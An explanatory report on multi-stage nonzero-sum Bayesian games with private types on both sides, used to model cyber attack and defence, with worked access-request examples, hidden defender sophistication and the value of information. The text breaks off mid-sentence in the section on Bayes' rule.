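# Multi-stage nonzero-sum Bayesian games with private types on both sides, as a model of cyber attack and defence

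## The one-stage game with a hidden attacker

A multi-stage nonzero-sum Bayesian game with private types on both sides is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In its cyber-security form, the two players are a defender, who runs a computer network, and a user of that network, who may be a legitimate employee or an attacker posing as one. They play over several rounds, called stages. Each player has private information about itself, called its type, and learns about the other from what it observes. "Nonzero-sum" means that one side's gain need not equal the other side's loss.

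*A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) presents a model of this kind for attackers who pick a particular target, study it, and then stay inside its systems for a long time disguised as ordinary users. Huang and Zhu cite a report that US companies in 2018 took 197 days on average to detect a data breach and 69 to contain it. For much of an intrusion, then, the defender does not know the intentions of the user she is dealing with. This report follows Huang and Zhu in calling the defender "she" and the user "he". The theory behind the model dates from the 1960s and is easiest to learn from a one-stage game in which only the user has private information.

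### A game against a known attacker

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff measures how much the player wants that outcome. In the access-request game, adapted from a table in Huang and Zhu, the user starts with a low-privilege account. He either requests higher privileges, which would let him reach resources that his account cannot, or does nothing. The defender either permits escalation or restricts it.

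Suppose for now that she knows he is an attacker. If he does not ask, both get 0. If he asks and she permits, she loses 2 and he gains 2. If he asks and she restricts, he has to use other techniques that are easier to detect, so she gains 3 and he loses 3.

The two move simultaneously in the sense that neither sees the other's choice before choosing, so the defender could set a rule on her server before any request comes in. Each player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a list of probabilities, one per action. The player then tries to maximise the expected payoff, the average weighted by those probabilities. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point as a set of strategies, one for each player, each of which maximises its player's payoff while the others stay fixed. He proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium point in mixed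 strategies.

Let q be the probability that the defender permits a request. A request then earns the attacker an expected 2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3, which is positive when q is above 0.6. There is no equilibrium with q above 0.6, because the attacker would make a request and the defender would then prefer to restrict. In the remaining equilibria, the attacker never makes a request, the defender permits with any probability up to 0.6, and both get 0.

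This game is rather dull because the defender never loses anything by refusing a request. She could refuse every request and do as well as under any other equilibrium rule. A real administrator cannot do that, since employees also need privileges and she often cannot tell which requests are theirs.

### Harsanyi's types

Game theorists had serious trouble analysing games in which players do not know each other's payoffs until the economist John Harsanyi found a way to do it. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, traced the difficulty to an infinite regress. If the defender does not know the user's payoffs, her choice depends on what she expects them to be. It also depends on what she thinks he expects her payoffs to be, on what she thinks he thinks she expects his to be, and so on. If these expectations are probability distributions,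 the analyst has to work with distributions over payoffs, then distributions over those distributions, with no final level.

His solution was to start the game with a lottery. Nature, a fictitious player with no interests of its own, draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that everybody knows. Each player sees only her own type, and then the players choose their actions. A type covers everything relevant that a player privately knows, including her payoffs, her resources and her information about the others. This turns ignorance about the rules of the game into ignorance about an earlier move, which theorists already knew how to treat. The known distribution also replaces the endless series of expectations about expectations, because each player can derive her beliefs about the others' types by conditioning the distribution on her own type. The probabilities that she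 assigns to the other player's types before play begins are her prior.

Types can represent more than hidden motives. Harsanyi listed three things a player may not know: the physical results of the actions, how much the players value those results, and which actions are available. He then reduced all three to ignorance about payoffs. An action that a player lacks can be treated as one that he has but that always gives him a very low payoff. This is convenient in security, where a defender rarely knows which exploits an attacker has, because the model can treat an attacker with a given exploit and an attacker without it as two types.

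In Harsanyi's second reading of the lottery, nature draws the players themselves from a large population of mixed types. This is probably the more natural picture for a network that handles a stream of users, and the prior is then the fraction of users who are attackers. In practice, the defender has no very satisfying way to estimate that fraction. Huang and Zhu propose using past experience or, failing that, equal probabilities for all types. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) proposes a risk assessment, in which the defender lists her system's vulnerabilities and estimates how likely somebody is to exploit each one.

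### Equilibrium when the user may be legitimate

The full access-request game adds a legitimate user, who benefits from higher privileges and whose work benefits the defender. Each cell of the table lists the defender's payoff first.

| | Attacker asks | Legitimate user asks | Either type does not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | −2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Restrict | 3, −3 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The user is an attacker with probability 0.5. He knows whether he is one, but the defender does not. She may also have a private type, but for now we assume that both players know everything about her.

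Huang and Zhu (2018), in *Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception*, analysed the same pair of matrices with letters in place of numbers, and gave the definition of equilibrium that it calls for. Write θ for the user's type, b(θ) for its prior probability, s for the defender's mixed strategy and t(θ) for the mixed strategy of a user of type θ. J₁ and J₂ are the expected payoffs of the defender and the user. The strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if

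Σ b(θ) J₁(s, t(θ), θ) ≥ Σ b(θ) J₁(s′, t(θ), θ) for every alternative s′,

J₂(s, t(θ), θ) ≥ J₂(s, t′, θ) for every type θ and every alternative t′,

where the sums run over the types. The defender has one strategy, and it must be best on average over the users she might be facing. The user has a separate strategy for each type, and each must be best for that type. An equilibrium always exists when types and actions are finite in number. One can see why by treating "ask if legitimate, do nothing if an attacker" as a single action of the user. There are four such plans in the access-request game, so it becomes an ordinary two-by-four game, to which Nash's theorem applies.

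We can find the equilibria by comparing each player's payoffs. As before, an attacker's request earns him 5q − 3, so he wants to ask only if q is above 0.6. A legitimate request earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so the legitimate user wants to ask whenever q is above 0.5. Let a be the probability that an attacker asks and l the probability that a legitimate user asks. Permitting gives the defender 0.5(−2a) + 0.5l and restricting gives her 0.5(3a) − 0.5l, so permitting is better when 2l is greater than 5a.

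If q is above 0.6, both types always ask, so a = l = 1, and the defender prefers to restrict. If q is between 0.5 and 0.6, only the legitimate user asks, and the defender prefers to permit everything. Neither case can be an equilibrium. At q = 0.6, the legitimate user asks and the attacker is indifferent between asking and not asking. The defender is willing to randomise if 2 = 5a, which gives a = 0.4. So in the first kind of equilibrium, the legitimate user always asks, the attacker asks with probability 0.4, and the defender permits with probability 0.6. The defender's expected payoff is 0.5(−0.8) + 0.5(1) = 0.1, the legitimate user's is 0.2, and the attacker's is 0.

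The second kind appears when q is 0.5 or less. Then the attacker stays away and the legitimate user has nothing to gain by asking. If nobody asks, the defender never applies her rule, so she has no reason to change it. Everybody gets 0. Whether this outcome is believable depends on what she would do if a request arrived, which Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not determine.

The attacker's 0.4 is the rate of asking at which the defender is indifferent between permitting and restricting. His own payoffs don't determine it, since asking more or less often would also earn him 0. In a population of 100 users, all 50 legitimate users ask and 20 of the 50 attackers ask, so two sevenths of the 70 requests are hostile. Permitting a hostile request leaves the defender 5 worse off than restricting it (−2 against 3), and permitting a legitimate one leaves her 2 better off, so she breaks even when two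 sevenths of requests are hostile.

That break-even point also makes the equilibrium sensitive to the prior. If attackers make up less than two sevenths of all users, the defender does better to permit requests even when every attacker asks, so the first equilibrium changes to one where everybody asks and she permits everything. With one attacker in a hundred users, her expected payoff is 0.97 and each attacker gets the full payoff of 2. Huang and Zhu call equal probabilities an "unbiased" prior for a defender without experience, but in this game that prior leads her to refuse four in ten requests, when she would grant them all under a prior below two sevenths.

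The payoffs matter just as much. Suppose a refused attacker lost 1 instead of 3, and the defender gained 1. An attacker would then ask whenever q exceeded one third, well below the level at which an employee would ask. Any rule lenient enough for employees would attract every attacker, the defender would respond by restricting, and the only remaining equilibrium would be the one in which nobody asks. Legitimate requests are possible in the original game because an attacker loses more from refusal, relative to what he could gain, than an employee does.

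### Why the payoffs do not sum to zero

In the access-request game, the payoffs in the attacker's column sum to zero (−2 and 2, 3 and −3). Those in the legitimate user's column do not, because he and the defender gain or lose together. Security measures often get in the way of ordinary work, so most models with a hidden attacker will contain a similar column.

Defence costs can also make the game nonzero-sum. In the same study, Huang and Zhu let the defender train staff against phishing emails or store and analyse all communication with a sensor. She pays for either measure whether or not there is an attack, and the attacker does not receive what she spends. Detection can have the same effect. The access-request game assumes that the defender gains exactly what the attacker loses when he is caught, but the two amounts need not be equal, and in the baseline game of the 2018 chapter they are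 separate quantities. The attacker may also have concerns that the defender does not share. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) cites the risk analyst Vicki Bier for two of these, the expense of mounting an attack and the propaganda value of the target.

Some of these departures from zero-sum matter less than others. Umsonst and colleagues studied a defender who sets the threshold of an alarm on an industrial process. A high threshold means fewer false alarms but lets a stealthy attacker do more without setting off the alarm. The defender does not know the attacker's goal, and one possible type has no goal, which represents the case of no attacker. Her cost is the cost of false alarms plus whatever the attacker gains, so the game is not zero-sum. The researchers could still find an equilibrium with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that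 computers solve quickly and reliably and that is also used for zero-sum games. This works because the false-alarm cost depends only on the defender's choice. Adding it to the attacker's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing what he wants to do.

The access-request game cannot be repaired in this way, because the combined payoff of the legitimate user and the defender depends on both whether the user requests access and whether the defender permits it.

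### What the zero-sum assumption would have supplied

Two-player zero-sum games are unusual in two ways. Every equilibrium gives a player the same payoff, so the game has a well-defined value. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, meaning that if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. Nash called games with this second property solvable and gave small examples of games without it. In one of them, two players each get 1 if their choices match and lose 10 if they do not. Both ways of matching are equilibria, but if the players aim for different ones, they each lose 10.

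The access-request game has neither property. It has no single value, since the defender gets 0.1 in one kind of equilibrium and 0 in the other. Its strategies also can't be interchanged. If the users of the first equilibrium face a defender from the second who refuses everything, each legitimate user loses 1 by asking and would rather stop. If users who never ask face the defender who permits with probability 0.6, the legitimate ones miss out on an expected 0.2. A player therefore has to know which equilibrium the other side has in mind, as well as find an equilibrium strategy.

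Maximin and minimax strategies can also differ when a game is not zero-sum. A maximin strategy maximises a player's guaranteed payoff, and a minimax strategy minimises the best payoff the opponent can get. In a zero-sum game the two coincide and are equilibrium strategies. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the security games used in practice, such as those that schedule police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on US flights, are not zero-sum. They give an example in which a defender can guard one of three targets, which the attacker values equally but she does not. Her only minimax strategy guards each with probability 1/3, and her only maximin strategy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

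They also differ in the access-request game. The defender's expected payoff is 0.5a(3 − 5q) + 0.5l(2q − 1). If q is between 0.5 and 0.6, neither term can be negative, so her expected payoff cannot fall below 0 however the two types behave. Outside that range it can, so the values in the range are her maximin strategies. To hold both types of user to a payoff of 0, she must permit with probability 0.5 or less. The two sets of strategies share only q = 0.5.

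In the 2018 chapter, Huang and Zhu suggest that a defender who does not know the attacker's utility can assume it is the opposite of her own and use the resulting zero-sum game as a worst-case analysis. This gives a valid lower bound on her payoff, and the assumption is harmless when she knows the user is an attacker. But when the user may be legitimate, it implies that an employee files requests hoping they will be refused. In the zero-sum solution, nobody makes a request and the defender permits with some probability between 0.5 and 0.6, for a value of 0. All probabilities in that range are equally good in the zero-sum game, but against real users, who want their requests granted, permitting with probability 0.5 earns her 0 and permitting with probability 0.6 earns her 0.1.

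This is less of a problem than it seems, for two reasons. First, a defender who can announce her rule in advance, and whom users believe, does not have to guess the equilibrium. She announces 0.6, the legitimate users ask for access, and she gets 0.1 whatever the attackers do. The airport and air-marshal systems use this leader-follower arrangement, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. Second, Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a broad class of games about allocating guards to targets, equilibrium strategies remain interchangeable even though the payoffs do not sum to zero. Their proof assumes that the attacker strikes one target at a time and that protecting a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The access-request game falls outside this class because restricting a legitimate user hurts both the defender and the user.

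### What one stage leaves out

The game ends once the defender grants or refuses the request, but real intrusions continue. A request for privileges is one phase in a longer sequence, and its value to the attacker depends on what he can reach from there. The payoff of 2 has to include the value of those later phases, as though the defender had no further chance to stop him.

The game ends after one stage, so the players cannot use anything they learn from it. In the first equilibrium, all the legitimate users ask but only 40 per cent of the attackers do, so a user who asks is more likely to be legitimate than one who does not. A defender who met the same user again could use that information, and an attacker who knew the defender was keeping track would have a reason to behave more like a legitimate user.

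The attacker in the one-stage game is also impatient, because there is no later payoff to wait for. Huang and Zhu contrast "smash and grab" attackers, who take a single reward and are then caught and removed, with persistent attackers, who give up immediate gains to stay hidden until they reach their real target. In the one-stage game, only the risk of an immediate refusal can make an attacker hold back.

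## Private types on both sides

The attacker in the one-stage game knows exactly how much he will lose from a refusal, but real attackers usually have to guess. A company whose analysts read the logs every day can look the same from outside as one with little more than a basic anti-virus program. In a game with private types on both sides, the defender also has a type that the attacker does not know.

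### What the defender's type stands for

Huang and Zhu call a defender sophisticated or primitive depending on factors such as her security awareness, her detection techniques and the completeness of her database of known malware. In the privilege-escalation game, both types can permit or restrict a request. When a sophisticated defender restricts an attacker's request, she is more likely than a primitive one to catch what he tries next, so she gains more and he loses more. A legitimate user loses the same amount whichever type restricts his request.

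A type can also describe a machine. A honeypot is a decoy computer that holds nothing of value but carries fake traffic to make it look real. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so anyone who does is revealed as an attacker. In the 2018 chapter, Huang and Zhu treat "real production system" and "honeypot" as types that an attacker has to tell apart. Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, describe the same problem for slices, the virtual networks that a 5G operator runs on shared equipment. Their defender types also differ in capability, so a defender with ample resources can move a slice away from a threat, while one with fewer resources may only be able to throttle traffic.

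Hiding a type differs from hiding an action. The attacker does not see whether the defender will permit his request until he has made it, but he can work out how often she will, because her rule has to be optimal for her. He cannot work out her type this way, because she did not choose it, so he needs a prior. Actions are also easier to observe than types. A user whose request fails knows that the defender restricted it, but not which type of defender he met, because both types sometimes restrict requests.

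Whether honeypots are modelled as an action or a type depends on where the model starts. A defender who is deciding how many to install is choosing an action, and an attacker could try to deduce the number from her costs. Once she has installed them, the share of honeypots on the network is his prior. A model with defender types starts at this later point, so it can be used to work out what a given level of deception is worth to her, but it leaves out her decision about how many honeypots to install.

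### One-sided, two-sided and neighbouring models

With one-sided incomplete information, only one player has a private type. The defender in the original access-request game had no private type, so she needed only one strategy. When the incomplete information is two-sided, each player knows its own type but not the other's, and needs a strategy for every type it might have.

Write θ₁ for the defender's type and θ₂ for the user's. Let b₁(θ₂ | θ₁) be the probability that a defender of type θ₁ assigns to user type θ₂, and b₂(θ₁ | θ₂) the reverse. The strategies s and t form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every θ₁ and every θ₂,

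Σ b₁(θ₂ | θ₁) J₁(s(θ₁), t(θ₂), θ₁, θ₂) ≥ Σ b₁(θ₂ | θ₁) J₁(s′, t(θ₂), θ₁, θ₂) for every alternative s′,

Σ b₂(θ₁ | θ₂) J₂(s(θ₁), t(θ₂), θ₁, θ₂) ≥ Σ b₂(θ₁ | θ₂) J₂(s(θ₁), t′, θ₁, θ₂) for every alternative t′,

where the first line sums over the user's types and the second over the defender's. The attacker now responds to a mixture of the two defenders' rules. This ties the defenders together: what a sophisticated defender would do affects how attackers treat a primitive one, although the two never meet.

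In a signalling game, only the user has a private type. He acts first, and the defender sees his action before choosing hers. Huang and Zhu present this model as a step towards the two-sided game. The order of moves makes little difference in the access-request game, because the defender's rule matters only if somebody requests access. The more important limitation is that the attacker has nothing to learn about the defender.

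Robust game theory uses no priors, and each player prepares for the worst case. This avoids estimating probabilities that nobody can measure very well, but it also ignores how common sophisticated defenders are. An attacker who reasons this way judges a request by the worst treatment any type of defender would give him, so one sophisticated defender in a thousand deters him as much as a majority would.

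### The access-request game with a hidden defender

Suppose the defender in the access-request game is either primitive or sophisticated. If a primitive defender restricts an attacker's request, she gains 3 and he loses 3. If she is sophisticated, both amounts are 8. The other payoffs are unchanged, so an attacker whose request succeeds still gains 2. Both types of defender think the user is an attacker with probability 0.5, and both types of user think the defender is sophisticated with probability d.

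As before, suppose legitimate users always ask and attackers ask with probability a. The primitive defender is indifferent between permitting and restricting when a = 0.4. The sophisticated defender gains more from catching an attacker, so she is indifferent at a = 0.2. If a is between these values, the primitive defender permits everything and the sophisticated one restricts everything. A request then earns an attacker 2(1 − d) − 8d = 2 − 10d, which is zero when d = 0.2.

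If d is below 0.2, this payoff is positive, so attackers ask more often until a reaches 0.4, at which point the primitive defender starts refusing some requests. She permits with probability (3 + 5d)/(5 − 5d), which leaves attackers indifferent, while the sophisticated defender refuses everybody. The primitive defender gets 0.1, as in the original game, and the sophisticated one gets 0.5(3.2) − 0.5(1) = 1.1.

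If d is above 0.2, the payoff is negative, so attackers ask less often until a falls to 0.2 and the sophisticated defender starts granting some requests. She permits with probability 1 − 0.2/d and the primitive defender permits everything. Both get 0.5(−0.4) + 0.5(1) = 0.3. There is still an equilibrium in which nobody asks and everybody gets 0, but except when d = 0.2, these are the only equilibria with any requests.

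| | Primitive defender | Sophisticated defender | Attacker | Legitimate user, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody knows her type | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 + 0.4d |
| Hidden type, d below 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 + 2d |
| Hidden type, d above 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |

The primitive defender gains from the bluff when d is above 0.2. Attackers who would ask 40 per cent of the time if they knew her type now ask only 20 per cent of the time, and she can grant every request without checking. Under a common prior, d is also the true share of sophisticated defenders, so the bluff works only if at least one defender in five is sophisticated. Below that share, the sophisticated defender gains from secrecy, because attackers treat her as primitive and she catches them at twice the rate at which they would otherwise approach her.

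A primitive defender therefore wants attackers to believe that sophisticated defenders are common, while a sophisticated defender wants attackers to believe they are rare, because her payoff drops from 1.1 to 0.3 as d passes the threshold.

The attackers do not lose on average, but some legitimate users do. The attackers get 0 in every row because they adjust how often they ask. At d = 0.5, the sophisticated defender grants 60 per cent of requests, when she would grant 80 per cent if everybody knew her type. Her employees get 0.2 instead of 0.6, while the primitive defender's employees get 1 instead of 0.2. Below the threshold, the sophisticated defender's employees do even worse because she refuses all their requests.

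### What the prior has to satisfy

The calculation assumed that everybody knew both the defender's 0.5 and the users' d. More general models relax this assumption in several ways. In Manea's *Bayesian Games*, each type has a belief about the other players' types, and the game has a common prior if conditioning a single probability distribution on each player's type yields all of these beliefs. The access-request game has a common prior for any value of d. The defender estimates the user's type and the user estimates the defender's, so multiplying their probabilities gives a joint distribution that fits both. Requiring a common prior therefore restricts beliefs little unless a player's belief depends on its own type.

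#### Correlated types

Multiplying the probabilities makes the types independent, so a player can't infer anything about the other's type from its own. Independence is doubtful for targeted attackers, who study networks in advance and presumably prefer weak ones. Farooq and Zhu draw both types from a joint distribution, which lets the types depend on each other.

Suppose that half of all defenders are sophisticated and half of all users are attackers, but that 60 per cent of the attackers end up with primitive defenders. The primitive defender's bluff now fails, even though an attacker puts d at 0.4, well above the old threshold. The primitive defender knows that 60 per cent of her users are attackers, which makes her more suspicious than the sophisticated defender. In the new equilibrium, attackers ask with probability 4/15, the sophisticated defender permits everything and the primitive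 one permits only a third of requests. The primitive defender gets 0.08, the same as she would get if everybody knew her type. Valuing a bluff therefore requires knowing how attackers choose their targets, as well as estimating how many defenders are sophisticated.

#### Separate priors

Players may also have beliefs that no common prior could produce. Suppose that both types of defender think half of their users are attackers. Attackers who have scouted the network think the defender is sophisticated with probability 0.1, while employees who have sat through her security training put the probability at 0.5. Under a common prior, the defender's type would be independent of the user's, because both types of defender expect the same share of attackers. Attackers and employees would then have to assign the same probability to her being sophisticated.

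Because employees and attackers disagree about how likely the defender is to be sophisticated, nobody makes a request in any equilibrium. For attackers to be indifferent, the primitive defender would have to permit seven requests in nine while the sophisticated one refused them all. Employees who think half of defenders are sophisticated would then expect only 39 per cent of their requests to succeed, so they would not ask. If they shared the attackers' estimate, they would expect 70 per cent to succeed and would keep asking.

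The model can handle players without a common prior as long as everybody knows what the others believe. One can treat each type as a separate player whose payoff is averaged over its own beliefs, and Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium when there are finitely many types and actions. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, extended this to many games with infinitely many types. Their condition is that some reference distribution exists, with independent types, such that every player assigns probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the reference. Finite sets of types always satisfy it. They also note that most existence proofs rely on a common prior, although critics find it implausible as a description of what players believe. Whether real attackers and defenders share one is an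 empirical question.

Players who are wrong about each other's beliefs are harder to analyse. In *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied a defender who shifts her resources among several targets. The attacker has only a probability distribution over how the system is set up and thinks the defender is playing the same game, but she knows both the set-up and what he believes. They modelled this as a hypergame, in which each player has its own version of the game. They looked for equilibria in which each side's behaviour matches what the other expects, since an attacker who saw something unexpected might realise he had misunderstood the situation.

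#### Beliefs about beliefs

In the access-request game, the defender knows d. A real defender has to guess what attackers believe about her, which leads to the same regress that Harsanyi faced. His types can include such beliefs as well as payoffs. Huang and Zhu mention attackers who learn the settings of a detection system from an insider. An attacker with such a source and one without it have the same payoffs but different beliefs about the defender, so the model treats them as two types. The defender's probabilities over these two types then describe her beliefs about what the attacker believes.

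In 1985, Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a universal type space, a set large enough to contain every coherent series of beliefs about payoffs, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Each type in it corresponds to one such series and also to a single probability distribution over the payoffs and the other players' types. A modeller who writes down two or four types is therefore choosing a small part of this space and assuming that the players know which part it is. Using the whole space is impractical because it is enormous, and Kojevnikov and Song cite a game with finitely many actions that has no Bayesian equilibrium when played on it.

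Even one extra level can change the result. Suppose half of the attackers are confident and think the defender is sophisticated with probability 0.1, while the other half are wary and put the probability at 0.5. All employees put it at 0.1. The defender knows these shares but cannot tell which kind of attacker she faces. The attackers' average estimate is 0.3, which is above the threshold. But in the equilibrium with requests, the wary attackers never ask and the confident ones ask with probability 0.8. The confident attackers make up for the wary ones, so the overall rate is 0.4 and the primitive defender gets 0.1, the same as if no attacker feared her.

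### When information hurts its owner

The table above shows that at d = 0.5, making the defender's type public would hurt legitimate users and not help attackers. Legitimate users get 0.6 on average when the type is hidden and 0.4 when everybody knows it, while attackers get 0 either way. More information can never hurt someone who is deciding alone, since he can ignore it, but it can hurt a player in a game because the other players respond to what he knows.

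An exercise in the 2018 chapter by Huang and Zhu isolates this effect. Nature picks one of two games with equal probability. Player 1 chooses A or B and player 2 chooses a or b. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Game 1: a | Game 1: b | Game 2: a | Game 2: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10 | 18, 4 | 10, 10 | 18, 18 |
| B | 7, 19 | 17, 17 | 14, 18 | 20, 20 |

If neither player knows which game they are in, player 1 does better with B whatever player 2 does. Player 2 is then indifferent between a and b, because both give him an average of 18.5. So there are many equilibria, with payoffs for player 1 ranging from 10.5 to 18.5. Huang and Zhu have in mind the one where player 2 plays b and both get 18.5. This is reasonable, since b would be strictly better for player 2 if there were any chance of player 1 choosing A.

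Now suppose that player 1 learns which game it is, and player 2 knows that she has learned it. She will play A in game 1 and B in game 2, because these are her better actions whatever he does. Against this plan, a gives player 2 an average of 14 and b gives him 12, so he switches to a. Player 1 then gets 10 in game 1 and 14 in game 2, for an average of 12, which is 6.5 less than when neither player knew the game. If player 2 also learns which game it is, they play A and a in game 1 and B and b in game 2, and each gets an average of 15. Player 1 does better in this case than when only she knows the game, but still worse than when neither player does.

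Player 1 is worse off because she cannot commit to ignoring what she knows. In game 1, if player 2 played b, switching from B to A would raise her payoff by 1 and lower his by 13. He protects himself by playing a, which lowers her payoff in both games. If she learned which game they were playing while he remained certain that she had not, he would keep playing b and her average payoff would be 19.

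Some theorists object to measuring the value of information by comparing equilibria of two different games. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argued that the informed and uninformed players should instead be part of one larger game, and showed that a player whose information alone improves then cannot end up worse off. The exercise is consistent with this result. Suppose player 2 thinks there is some chance, however small, that player 1 knows which game it is. That breaks his tie in favour of a, so player 1 gets 12 if she is informed and 10.5 if she is not. His suspicion that she knows harms her, even if he is wrong. The tie makes the exercise unusually sensitive to his beliefs, but a defender considering a new detection tool still has to consider what attackers will think she has, as well as what she will learn from it.

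Zero-sum games are simpler in this respect, because a player's equilibrium payoff is also the most that she can guarantee. Private information gives her more strategies to choose from and takes none away, so it cannot lower this guarantee. Information that both players receive can lower it. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, give an example with two equally likely games. In both, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if they both choose their first action, and in the second game she also wins 1 if they both choose their second. All other payoffs are 0. She gets an average of 1/3 if neither player knows which game it is, 1/2 if only she knows and 1/4 if both do. In Huang and Zhu's exercise, by contrast, the player gets more when both know (15) than when only she knows (12).

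Outside zero-sum games, extra information does not always help the player who receives it. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, constructed examples in which information helps everybody, only the player who gets it, only the player who does not, or nobody. They found that zero-sum games protect a player from being harmed by information only when the players have common beliefs, and that even a small departure from zero-sum payoffs or common beliefs can make a player want to refuse information. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, proved that information can have negative marginal value in almost any game unless one restricts how the game may change. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identified one class of exceptions, in which a single outcome is best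 for every player, but an attacker and a defender are unlikely to be playing such a game.

People seem to understand at least the simpler cases. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) paired participants in a laboratory, showed them two possible games and let each choose whether to learn, at no cost, which one they would play. Their partner heard about this choice before the game began. Participants recognised that declining the information could make their partner more cooperative, and they declined it at rates consistent with what the theory predicts for rational players.

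## Stages, observations and the updating of beliefs

In the games described so far, the players receive all their information before they move. In a game with several stages, they also learn by watching each other, and an attacker can choose his actions based partly on what the defender will conclude from them.

### From phases to stages

Security analysts usually describe a targeted intrusion as a sequence of phases. The attacker studies the target, gains a foothold (often through a phishing email), obtains higher privileges, moves to other machines, and finally steals data or damages equipment. Well-known versions of this sequence include Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE's ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack methods. Huang and Zhu turn the phases into the stages of a game, numbered 0 to K. At each stage, both players choose from a finite list of actions, and the result determines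 where the next stage starts. The lists change from stage to stage, since training staff to spot phishing helps at entry and restricting privileges helps later.

The game ends after stage K. In the 2018 chapter, Huang and Zhu justify this by assuming that the attacker can't skip a stage and has no reason to return to an earlier one because his target lies at the end.

In other models, phases can repeat. In *ADAPTD*, Kim, Zhu and Dán (2026) describe an attacker who breaks into one part of a network, scans for weaknesses, crosses into the next part and starts again. They treat each crossing (lateral movement) as a new break-in (initial access) because the methods for the two overlap so much. In the ATT&CK catalogue, 58 per cent of the recorded examples of lateral movement also appear as examples of initial access, and these examples cover 89 per cent of lateral movement techniques.

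This overlap shows that the stage model assumes a rather well-informed defender. If each stage stands for a phase, she always knows which phase a possible intrusion has reached, even though she does not know whether there is an intrusion. A real defender who notices someone misusing a password may not know whether the intruder has just arrived or has been inside for months.

### Histories, states and strategies

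The defender's action at stage k is a₁ᵏ and the user's is a₂ᵏ. The history hᵏ lists both players' actions from stage 0 to stage k − 1. It excludes stage k because each player sees the other's action one stage late. The players therefore move simultaneously within a stage, as they did in the one-stage game, and each knows the other's action by the start of the next stage.

The state xᵏ is a summary of the history, such as the user's location, his privilege level or the condition of the plant's sensors. A transition function fᵏ gives the next state:

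xᵏ⁺¹ = fᵏ(xᵏ, a₁ᵏ, a₂ᵏ).

*Adaptive Strategic Cyber Defense for Advanced Persistent Threats in Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) gives a simple example. A user who asks for privileges gets high access if the defender permits the request and medium access if she restricts it. A user who does not ask has low access. The state transition is deterministic, so the initial state and the history determine the current state.

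States are useful because the number of possible histories grows quickly. The access-request game has four combinations of moves per stage, so ten stages produce 4¹⁰ histories, or just over a million, while the state might be only one of three privilege levels.

A behavioural strategy σᵢᵏ(aᵢᵏ | hᵏ, θᵢ) gives the probability that player i takes action aᵢᵏ at stage k, given the history and the player's own type. At stage 0 there is no history, so this is the same as the one-stage game's mixed strategy for each type. Each player tries to maximise a cumulative payoff, the expected value of

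Jᵢ⁰ + Jᵢ¹ + … + Jᵢᴷ,

where Jᵢᵏ is player i's payoff at stage k and depends on the state, both actions and both types. There is no discounting, so a reward at the last stage is worth as much to an attacker as the same reward at the first.

Types stay fixed throughout the game, so what the defender learns at one stage still holds at the next. This assumption rules out an attacker who steals an employee's account partway through the game, after the employee has built up a good record. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by modelling a network that starts clean and an attacker who arrives at an unknown later time.

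### Why the payoffs carry noise

When payoffs depend on types, players can learn each other's types from their own payoffs, and the types would then stay private for only one stage. If the defender in the access-request game permits a request, she gets −2 if the user is an attacker and 1 if he is legitimate, so she could identify his type from her payoff. An attacker whose request fails could identify her type in the same way, because he loses 3 to a primitive defender and 8 to a sophisticated one.

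Huang and Zhu prevent this by adding a random term to each stage payoff to represent the other factors that affect it, so a defender who gets a low payoff at one stage can't be sure that an intruder caused it. In the chapter's case study the noise averages zero, so it leaves the expected payoffs unchanged.

However, noise that averages zero may still be too small to hide the user's type. If it never exceeded 1 in either direction, the defender would get between −3 and −1 from an attacker and between 0 and 2 from a legitimate user, so she could still tell them apart. If the noise is normally distributed, she can never be certain, but her payoff is still evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/6 chance that the user is an attacker, permits his request and gets −2. She should raise that probability to 0.95 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only to 0.25 if the standard deviation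 is 3.

Huang and Zhu's players update their beliefs from moves and ignore payoffs. This is correct only if they do not see their payoffs during the game, which is a stronger assumption than that they see them with noise. In the general model of Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, players see a reward only if the modeller explicitly includes it among their observations. Late payoffs are realistic for a defender, since stolen data may not turn up for months. An attacker usually finds out sooner what he has lost in an attempt.

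### Bayes' rule for both players

Let bᵢᵏ(θⱼ | hᵏ, θᵢ) be the probability that player i, whose own type is θᵢ, assigns to the other player's type being θⱼ after the history hᵏ. At stage 0 this is the prior. When player i sees the other's action aⱼᵏ, the new belief is

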